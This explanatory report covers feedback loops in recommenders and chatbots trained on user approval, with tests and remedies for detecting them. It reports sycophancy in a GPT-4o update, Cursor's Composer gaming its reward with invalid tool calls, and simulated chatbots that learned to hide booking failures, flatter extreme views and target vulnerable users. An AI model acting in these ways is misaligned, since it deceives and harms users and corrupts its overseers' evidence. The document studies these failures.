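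## What has happened in products that learn from their users' attention and approval?

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see, learn mostly from clicks and viewing time. Companies have also begun to train chatbots and coding assistants on their users' reactions. These closed loops involve far more people than any laboratory study, but the companies control the data. The evidence therefore comes from simulations, outside experiments and audits, and a few accounts that companies have published.

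### What the early models assumed

Two models from the late 2010s predict different kinds of harm because they make different assumptions about users. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose tastes never change. At every step, each user picks one item they haven't picked before. Users know fairly well what they like but favour items near the top of the list. The model multiplies the appeal of the item in position *n* by *n*^−0.8, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it appeals to them more than 6.3 times as much.

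The researchers compared the overlap between similar users' choices with the overlap that ideal recommendations would produce. When they trained a recommender once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained it at every step, the excess overlap kept growing without making the recommendations more useful. This happened with every method except random recommendation. Users who got the least value from their choices tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. Because users' tastes were fixed, these effects came only from the recommender changing which items people picked and then learning from those picks.

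Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assumed instead that recommendations change what people want. In their simulation, clicking an item typically raises the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it lowers interest by the same amount. Interest sets the chance of a click, which is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. Users therefore click an item they already like more often than they ignore it, so their interest in it keeps growing, while their interest in a disliked item keeps falling.

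More accurate recommenders drove users' interests to extremes faster. A system given the user's exact current interests did so sooner than systems that had to learn them from clicks, and random recommendations were slowest. The fastest system did not use current interests and instead showed the items for which a click raised interest most.

The result depends on clicks raising interest. Jiang and colleagues drew the effect of a click at random from a range centred on zero, so a click lowers interest in about half the items. They state that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but under their update rule, interest in the items that clicks make less interesting drifts back towards the middle, as it would for a song that people tire of.

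### What researchers found on live platforms

A brief change in what a short-video platform shows its users can have lasting effects. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a randomised experiment on a campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% compared with a control group. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

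Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it had too little data to correct the estimate. The campaign forced it to show some, people responded, and it kept recommending similar videos afterwards. This is the hot stove effect in reverse, because an outside intervention broke a selection effect.

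Because the campaign was randomly assigned, it clearly caused the increase, but the reason is less certain. The recommender may have detected an existing taste for celebrities, or the campaign may have created one. Either would lead to more viewing and more celebrity recommendations. Luo and colleagues support their explanation with changes in the mix of videos and with differences between users who had previously seen more or less celebrity content. Even if they are right, the recommender learned more about what people would watch at 3 a.m. without learning whether they would rather have been asleep, and its better predictions defeated the purpose of the campaign.

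Other studies compare what people engage with to what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking algorithm with a feed that put the newest posts first. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to people on the other side of politics, and readers said these posts made them feel worse. Users also didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Ranking by stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content but might have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold.

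*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reanalyses these data, reports that participants supplied both feeds at the same time. Differences between the feeds therefore can't come from the day's news. But neither feed is free of the feedback loop, since past recommendations may have influenced which accounts people follow. The audit shows that clicks are a biased signal of what people say they want, but because it compares rankings at only one moment, it doesn't show whether repeated retraining makes the bias worse.

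A newer study of X, formerly Twitter, had similar results. Stanford (2026) reports that its researchers found the content of the "For You" feed conflicted with users' stated personal values. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that people who identified as Democrats saw more content designed to provoke anger, for reasons that remain unclear.

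*How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025) describes what happened when researchers reduced the toxic content that people saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A combined index of engagement fell by only 0.054 standard deviations, but daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%. People partly made up for this by spending more time on other sites, such as Reddit. An algorithm that learns from engagement would thus have some incentive to show toxic posts, and the effect on Facebook is large enough to matter to a company whose advertising revenue depends on users' time.

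Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the ranking algorithm did. But the two are hard to separate in a closed loop, because earlier choices train the algorithm and earlier rankings affect later choices.

In controlled experiments, researchers can set the ranking rule themselves. One of the two experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that personalising a ranking and rewarding engagement together increased polarisation and the reading of ideologically extreme content. This is causal evidence only for the combination. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that results depend on people's predispositions and the design of the system. It also notes that field studies are usually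 short and that simulations rest on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. A single estimate of the effect of recommender loops would therefore be of little use.

### Thumbs, hearts and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

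OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update partly to users' ratings. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI had given a simpler explanation in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

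The review before release also failed. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update partly because of good results in a small user trial, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward agreement, a model trained partly on their ratings will also tend to do well in a trial that counts their ratings, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy.

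This loop was also short, because the ratings came from conversations with earlier models and OpenAI withdrew the new model within days. The episode is evidence that approval can make a model worse when other signals are too weak, but it doesn't show that approval and sycophancy amplify each other over many rounds.

Meta has published a more controlled test. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three models, which differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had received in training:

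| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models' tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The p-value of 0.034 overstates the evidence for the 9.7% increase, because the calculation assumes that messages are independent even though the same person may send many.

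The reward went wrong with farewells because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, which made messages with "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the model with the highest weight said "bye" in every reply.

Ending conversations early can also raise the share of a chatbot's messages that get hearts without pleasing anyone more. Suppose one conversation in 50 ends with a heart, and the chatbot sends an average of 20 messages per conversation. That is one heart per 1,000 messages, or 0.1%. If the chatbot cuts conversations to 16 messages and just as many end with a heart, the rate becomes one in 800, a 25% increase, only because there are fewer unmarked messages. This effect needn't explain Meta's result, since the change in tone probably mattered too,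 but counting hearts per conversation would help to separate the two.

### Coding assistants that retrain on live use

Cursor's autocompletion model became more selective when it scored higher for showing nothing than for showing a suggestion the user would probably reject. The company's coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid bad scores in undesirable ways, two of which Jackson and colleagues report.

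Cursor's agent, Composer, often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the chance of success is 30%. Attempting the task then gives an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while an invalid call avoids any penalty because the example is discarded. This is a selection effect, since Composer's behavior affected which of its failures entered the training data. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

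Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no reason to stop asking. The share of replies with edits began to fall sharply, which the engineers noticed through monitoring, and they changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will complain. Their trial results give this some support. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code. But complaints help only if the user can see the problem and the system keeps the record. The broken tool calls weren't penalized because Cursor had discarded the records of them.

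Attention affects the reward even in a simple accept-or-reject system. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's autocompletion training. The plugin records an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user does something else or ten seconds pass. If a programmer turns away to talk to a colleague, the plugin therefore records a good suggestion as rejected. This is the opposite of the error in the passenger's car, where silence was counted as approval.

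### Learning which users will approve

A chatbot has more information about its user than a feed has about an anonymous reader, and it can use that information to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this in simulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing the users. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations, which supplied the next round's data.

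The simulated users gave approval in ways that harmful behaviour could exploit:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To play down the risks |
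| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar ones emerged in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The booking case is the clearest example of an agent controlling exposure, because the model learns to hide the error from the user, who rates only what they can see.

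In the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers then made only some of the users easy to exploit. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. Targeting vulnerable users in this way earns more reward than giving everyone honest advice. Suppose vulnerable users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Honest advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while encouraging only the vulnerable users and advising the rest honestly earns 1. The gain of 0.04 would barely show in average satisfaction, but the harm to the vulnerable users could be severe.

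Mixing standard safety data into the training examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of them. It did improve the models' scores on public tests, which made them look safer than they were. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking case the trained model stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking, for instance by questioning the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to catch this than the lies.

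Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerabilities into the simulation, so we can't infer from the 2% result how many real people would reward such behaviour. They acknowledge that some of the setups are unrealistic, particularly the one in which a harmful choice leads to a good experience. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. In Meta's experiment, a live product also drifted towards whatever attracted hearts, though this was much milder. Neither study tested whether a model would pick out vulnerable users. Training on feedback from paid raters should carry less of this risk, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer.

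### Accidental loops and rewarded ones

The car that mislabelled a mural gained nothing from the mistake, but the car that planned 90 days of statue tours earned more reward by changing its passenger's tastes. Engineers can fix the first loop by correcting the data, but accurate data would only help the second car carry out its plan.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this distinction. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is any change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. An incentive to cause it is *present* if the change would improve the system's score. The incentive is *hidden* if the training method gives the system no way to learn from that benefit. For example, a recommender trained to predict only the next click may score much higher if its users become more predictable, yet never learn to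 make them so. The incentive is *revealed* if the training method does let the system learn from the benefit. A revealed incentive may still not be *pursued*, for example because the change is too hard to learn.

Krueger and colleagues show that changing the training method can reveal such an incentive, even if the reward stays the same. In one test, an agent can cooperate or defect on each turn. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point on the next turn. The training rule counts only the current turn, so the agent should always defect, and agents trained this way normally did.

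The researchers then added *population-based training*, in which several agents learn in parallel and the system periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate collected the delayed points and scored better, so the system copied them. In large populations, cooperation often spread, although no individual agent's training rule rewarded it.

The researchers saw a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, where each article shown increased the reader's interest in its topic and readers who disliked their recommendations tended to leave. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. When the researchers compared equally accurate recommenders, part of that difference remained, but only above 60% accuracy. Some shift is guaranteed by the simulation's design, so only the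 extra shift counts as evidence. Moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own changes, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well for the news recommender.

Companies may unintentionally favour models that make users dependent when they choose between versions. OpenAI looks at usage patterns when it tests a new version of ChatGPT, and Han and colleagues suggest retention, meaning whether people come back, as a future training signal. Suppose engineers train every version on single reactions but keep the one whose users return most often. If some versions make people more dependent on the chatbot, this choice will favour them, even though no training rule rewarded dependence. None of the companies' accounts shows that this has happened. A trial of a few days would be unlikely to reveal it, because people may take months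 to change.

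## How can designers detect a self-reinforcing loop and limit it?

Designers can rarely tell from a log of normal use whether a loop is reinforcing itself, because the system's own choices influenced every measurement in it. To find out, they have to temporarily change what people see in ways that don't depend on the system's current estimates.

### Tests that interrupt the loop

The simplest test is to switch off the agent's cues or its adaptation. Suppose the passenger looked at each statue for 2 seconds in the first week, and looks for 2.5 seconds now that the car slows down. If the car returns to its original speed and the looks drop straight back to 2 seconds, the increase was a measurement effect. If they stay near 2.5, the passenger has changed, perhaps by growing fond of statues or just by getting into the habit of looking up at that corner. Switching off only the adaptation stops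 the learning but leaves the car's driving as it is. If the passenger's responses keep drifting, the cause may be a judgement effect or a preference change. Neither version reveals a selection effect unless the car also passes things it had been avoiding.

Some recommender companies already collect data of this kind by sometimes withholding recommendations. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) uses this *holdback* data to estimate what people would have played without a recommendation. If someone would have streamed an album anyway, an ordinary log records the recommendation as a success even though it changed nothing. Adding holdback data to the training data made predictions for recommended items better calibrated than the existing production model's.

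Randomised exposure varies what people see rather than only removing something. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of a random subset of everything else.

Designers could toss a coin to choose between two speeds as the car passes each object. Comparing how much passengers look at objects at each speed would reveal the measurement effect, and sending the car to neglected fountains at random would reveal the selection effect. Designers could also randomly choose which passengers see many statues, then return everyone to the same routes. If the chosen passengers still liked statues more than the others did, that could reveal preference change. To detect a judgement effect, designers could randomise how smoothly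 the car drives for a week and then ask everyone about the same stop.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) analyses how comparing two versions of a system can mislead if both learn from the same data. Suppose only one version of the car explores, and it discovers that passengers like fountains. The other version retrains on the shared data and learns this too, without taking any dull detours, so exploration looks useless in the trial. Separate datasets would prevent this but leave each version with less to learn from. Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues explain in *Breaking the Loop* (2026) that large ranking models like the one at YouTube Music can't train on the small amount of data from one experiment.

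A fixed set of probe items makes judgement effects and preference changes easier to see. Once a month, the passenger could compare the same 20 pairs of photographs at home and rate the same recorded stops. Lower ratings for all the stops, with no change in their order, would suggest a stricter standard. If the passenger began to choose statues over fountains, their preferences would probably have changed.

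The wording of the question has to stay the same too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing only the question can shift the preferences people express, although the effect depended on the task. Seeing the same photographs every month may make people like them more, so each session should include some new ones.

Probe items can show that a passenger has changed, but not that the car caused the change. A yoked control, like the one Knox and colleagues used with Tetris trainers, can help test the car's role. One passenger rides in a car that adapts to them, and a second rides in a car that copies the first car's speeds and routes. If both grow fonder of statues, exposure alone can explain the change. Likewise, if both look for longer, a measurement effect alone can explain it. If only the first passenger changes, the cause may be the car's response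 to them, such as selecting things they already liked. Because tastes differ, the test needs many pairs of passengers.

### Planting a mistake

Designers can test for self-reinforcement directly by planting a wrong label and timing how long it lasts. The silent change of enemy in the OLIVE experiments worked similarly, because it made the system's estimates wrong at a known moment.

In the car's linear loop, this test also measures the loop gain. If *a* is the update rate and *r* is the share of the planted error left after one round, then

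*G* = 1 − (1 − *r*)/*a*

With an update rate of 0.5 and no loop, half the error remains after one round. If 75% remains, the gain is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

For a car with a cut-off, designers can instead count how many drives a false "interesting" label lasts. Suppose the mural has a true interest of 0.35, the cut-off is 0.5 and random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If slowing down adds 0.2 to the reading, the false label has a 31% chance of disappearing on each drive and lasts 3.2 drives on average. If slowing down adds nothing, the chance is 93% and the label lasts 1.1 drives on average.

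Designers can plant a false "interesting" label to test mainly for a measurement effect, or a false "boring" label to test for selection, since the car may never return to a "boring" object and correct the mistake. But a quick recovery doesn't prove that the final estimate is right. With a gain of 0.5, the planted error gradually fades, yet the car's estimate settles at twice the passenger's true interest.

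### Why agreement can rise without a better signal

An agent may be causing the user responses it predicts, so designers may be wrong to take growing agreement between its predictions and those responses as a sign that it has learned more about the user.

Suppose the passenger has no preferences among roadside objects, but looks at 80% of those the car slows down for and 20% of the rest. The car labels half the objects "interesting" by tossing a coin, and slows down for them. The passenger's looks will match the labels 80% of the time. If slowing becomes more noticeable and the rates change to 90% and 10%, agreement rises to 90%, although the labels are still random. If a separate coin toss decides when the car slows down, agreement falls to 50%. Agreement is therefore useful evidence only when the agent's predictions don't influence what the person sees.

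The same problem can affect chatbots. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated choices aren't necessarily evidence of an independent preference.

More data on a user's choices may not help designers detect a loop. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. Some of these users mistake a fixed share of bad results for good ones. For example, if an option works half the time and a user mistakes a fifth of its failures for successes, that user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 60% of the time. The paper proves that an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two apart. In its simulations, several classifiers did no better than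 chance at distinguishing them.

Intervening can also reveal another kind of bias, in which people discount bad results that contradict what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues made a simulated user's favoured option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave it up, while biased ones kept choosing it. The two groups' choices differed by 90% after 16 rounds when the observer forced users to keep trying the option, and after 27 rounds when users chose freely. Unbiased users went through fewer forced failures when they chose freely, an average of 9.6 instead of 16.1.

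The evidence comes only from simulated users, and the test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on beliefs. The researchers also consider 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real people, and they want to limit any testing to low-stakes settings where people have consented. Planting labels in a car requires similar care, even though the labels change only how the car drives past a mural.

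### Correcting for what people looked at

Designers can correct for a selection effect if they know how often users looked at each kind of object. Suppose objects of types A and B each pass the user 1,000 times, and each type interests the user 20% of the times the user looks at it. The agent gets the user to look at A 90% of the time and at B 30% of the time.

The log contains 180 responses to A and 60 to B, which makes A appear three times as interesting. *Inverse-propensity weighting* divides each count by the chance that the user looked. This gives 180/0.9 = 200 for A and 60/0.3 = 200 for B, so we would expect 200 responses to each if the user had looked every time.

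The correction makes the estimates fair on average, but not equally precise:

| Looking rate | Expected responses | Corrected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 200 | about 13 |
| 30% | 60 | 200 | about 25 |
| 1% | 2 | 200 | about 141 |
| 0% | 0 | none | – |

At a looking rate of 1%, each response counts as 100, and there is a 14% chance of getting no responses. Matching the precision for type B would take about 32 times as many encounters. If the rate is zero, designers can't estimate the user's interest with any weighting.

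Designers often *clip* the weights (cap them at a maximum value) to stop a few responses from dominating. But this brings back some of the bias. With a maximum weight of 10, the expected estimate at a 1% looking rate is 20 instead of 200. Ranganathan and colleagues tried several versions of inverse-propensity weighting at YouTube Music, including clipped ones. Training was unstable, so they never tested the method on listeners.

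The method also fails if looking changes the response itself. Suppose the agent's cue makes type A seem important, and 30% of looks now produce a response instead of 20%. The log contains 270 responses, and dividing by the looking rate of 0.9 gives 300. Even though that rate is correct, designers can't tell from the result what the user would have thought without the cue. To find out, they need to remove the cue on randomly chosen occasions.

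A similar error arises if users look mainly when they are already interested. Suppose users look at type B 30% of the time and respond after 40% of those looks. On the other occasions, they would have responded only 10% of the time if they had looked. Per 1,000 occasions, the corrected estimate is 400 responses, but users would have responded only 190 times if they had looked every time. Designers therefore need to randomise exposure, which the agent controls, instead of relying only on looks that users chose to make.

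### Remedies on a live music service

Ranganathan and colleagues compared several remedies on the YouTube Music homepage, where the ranking model retrains continuously on the last four weeks of use. Each test ran for two weeks and reached millions of daily visitors. The table gives a figure only where the change was statistically significant:

| Change to the system | Engagement with releases up to 7 days old | Engagement with music new to the listener | Homepage engagement |
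|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of new releases before display | – | – | −0.28% |
| Give recent data more weight | – | +0.91% | – |
| Correct for screen position and device | −3.39% | +4.70% | – |
| Estimate uncertainty but don't use it in ranking | +1.87% | – | – |
| Raise the scores of uncertain items before display | +3.30% | – | – |
| Give uncertain examples more weight in training | – | −1.46% | −0.40% |

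Raising the scores of new releases worked for only a few days, so a two-day trial would have made the remedy look successful. Listeners ignored many of the extra recommendations, which then entered the training data, and other parts of the system demoted items that listeners kept passing over.

Guaranteed exploration addresses selection by giving neglected items some chance of being shown. Raising the looking rate from 1% to 5% in the earlier example would cut the standard error from 141 to 63, but people would see more things they don't want. At YouTube Music, favouring uncertain items increased engagement with new releases the most, but it slightly reduced the variety of artists and didn't lead people to more music that was new to them. Over half the increase also appeared when the model estimated uncertainty but didn't use it for ranking, which the researchers can't fully explain. The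 two confidence intervals overlap, so the extra benefit of exploration is uncertain.

Designers can reduce measurement and selection effects by modelling exposure in the reward model. YouTube Music did this by adding a small network that learned how screen position and device affect clicks, then removing that effect when ranking songs. The correction helped music new to the listener but hurt new releases, perhaps because those by popular artists had benefited from the old bias. It also changed the range of the scores, so engineers would have to retune other parts of the system.

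Designers could include the car's speed in the reward model and predict the passenger's response at a standard speed. They would still need some drives at randomised speeds to separate the effect of speed from the passenger's interest.

Weighting recent feedback more heavily helps when people's standards or tastes change. This includes methods such as COACH that rely on feedback relative to the agent's usual behaviour. However, it leaves less data to average over. If each week counts half as much as the one after it, four weeks of data give about the same precision as 2.6 equally weighted weeks. The current policy has also influenced recent responses more than older ones.

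Combining these remedies doesn't simply add their benefits together. When the researchers combined the position correction with extra weight on uncertain examples, homepage engagement fell by 0.43% and new releases up to seven days old still did worse. That test ran for only one week, and even two weeks are too short to show how a remedy affects people's habits over months.

### Other ways to weaken the loop

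Designers can remove a signal that the agent controls. OLIVE's first-fixation rule does this by ignoring repeated looks. But this also discards any genuine information in the signal, such as a passenger's long look at a statue they love. Removing gaze time doesn't stop the car from choosing which objects the passenger sees.

Slower or batched updates reduce overshooting and give designers time to test each policy before it collects the next dataset. But they also make real mistakes last longer, and in the car's linear loop they don't change the estimate the loop settles on. When the user is learning too, as with a brain-controlled cursor, the decoder has to adapt at a rate that suits the user's own learning.

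Separate evaluators who don't see the agent's cues can provide labels that the cues haven't influenced. They also aren't used to the agent's behaviour, so they may notice a decline that its regular user has stopped minding. This takes extra labour and works best when there is a shared standard, such as a safe distance from cyclists, because separate evaluators can't judge personal preferences like whether the passenger likes statues.

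### Penalties on changing what people want

These remedies don't necessarily stop an agent from benefiting when it changes someone's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting such changes before release and penalising them during training.

First, they train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how a user's preferences will develop under a new recommender. They then score the recommender's choices against the user's preferences at that point, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. Training maximises the sum of the three scores, so the recommender's total score rises less when it creates tastes the user would not otherwise have had.

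The researchers tested this on simulated users. Some recommenders planned for the long term, while others considered only the next choice:

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Next choice, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
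| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty cut the long-term recommender's engagement, measured by users' current tastes, by about 30%. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but it was the training objective, so the increase mainly shows that training worked. The simulation also gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate users, because some preferences made them more predictable and easier to engage.

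A company would have to rely on the learned user model, which can underestimate the harm. In one test, the model estimated a total of 7.17 for an unpenalised recommender whose true total was 3.36, though it still ranked the penalised version higher. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and that it may penalise harmless changes.

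In the earlier 90-day example, statue tours earned 570 points and the direct route 540. Scored by the passenger's first-day tastes, the tours earn 3 × 90 = 270 points, while the direct route still earns 540. Adding the two scores gives 840 for the tours and 1,080 for the direct route, so a car with this penalty would take the direct route.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting both the total change in preferences over a period and the change in any single step, relative to a baseline policy. If designers can't observe preferences directly, they can compare people's choices in a fixed setting, as with the monthly photographs.

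### A protocol for the passenger's car

The following procedure combines these tests for the car. Its numbers are illustrative and would need a pilot study with real passengers.

1. **Set a baseline.** For two weeks, the car chooses its speed and route without using its estimates of the passenger's interests. The passenger compares the probe photographs at home and agrees to later tests, including planted labels.
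2. **Log the context of every response.** For each object, the car stores its estimate, the policy version, the speed, the time in view, any braking and where the passenger looked. It also stores the probability with which it chose that speed and route. "Didn't look" and "looked without responding" are separate entries.
3. **Randomise some exposure.** On a quarter of encounters, if traffic allows, a coin toss sets the speed at 8 or 10 metres per second. The car also visits every type of object on at least 5% of opportunities. It never randomises its distance from cyclists, and an evaluator who hasn't seen the passenger's reactions reviews recordings of close passes.
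4. **Estimate the loop gain.** Suppose the car slows from 10 to 8 metres per second when its estimate rises by 0.4, and the randomised encounters show that this raises the reading by 0.1. The gain is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Once a month, the car also plants a few wrong labels in both directions and counts the drives until they disappear. It keeps the resulting data out of later training.
5. **Stop updating when a warning appears.** The designers freeze the policy if the gain exceeds 0.5, if planted labels last twice as long as they do at randomised speeds, or if agreement rises only on drives where the car chose the speed. They also freeze it if the passenger's choices between the photographs change clearly.

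The third step takes time. If the passenger looks at about half the objects, the car needs roughly 200 encounters at each speed to measure the difference with a standard error of 5 percentage points. At 40 objects a day, that takes 40 days. Randomising only a tenth of encounters would be less noticeable but take 100 days.

The designers freeze the policy and return the car to its baseline driving for a week. If the passenger's extra looking disappears, they correct for exposure before training again. If neglected objects turn out to be popular, they increase exploration. If the passenger still prefers statues at home, the designers show the passenger their earlier choices and ask which tastes the car should follow.
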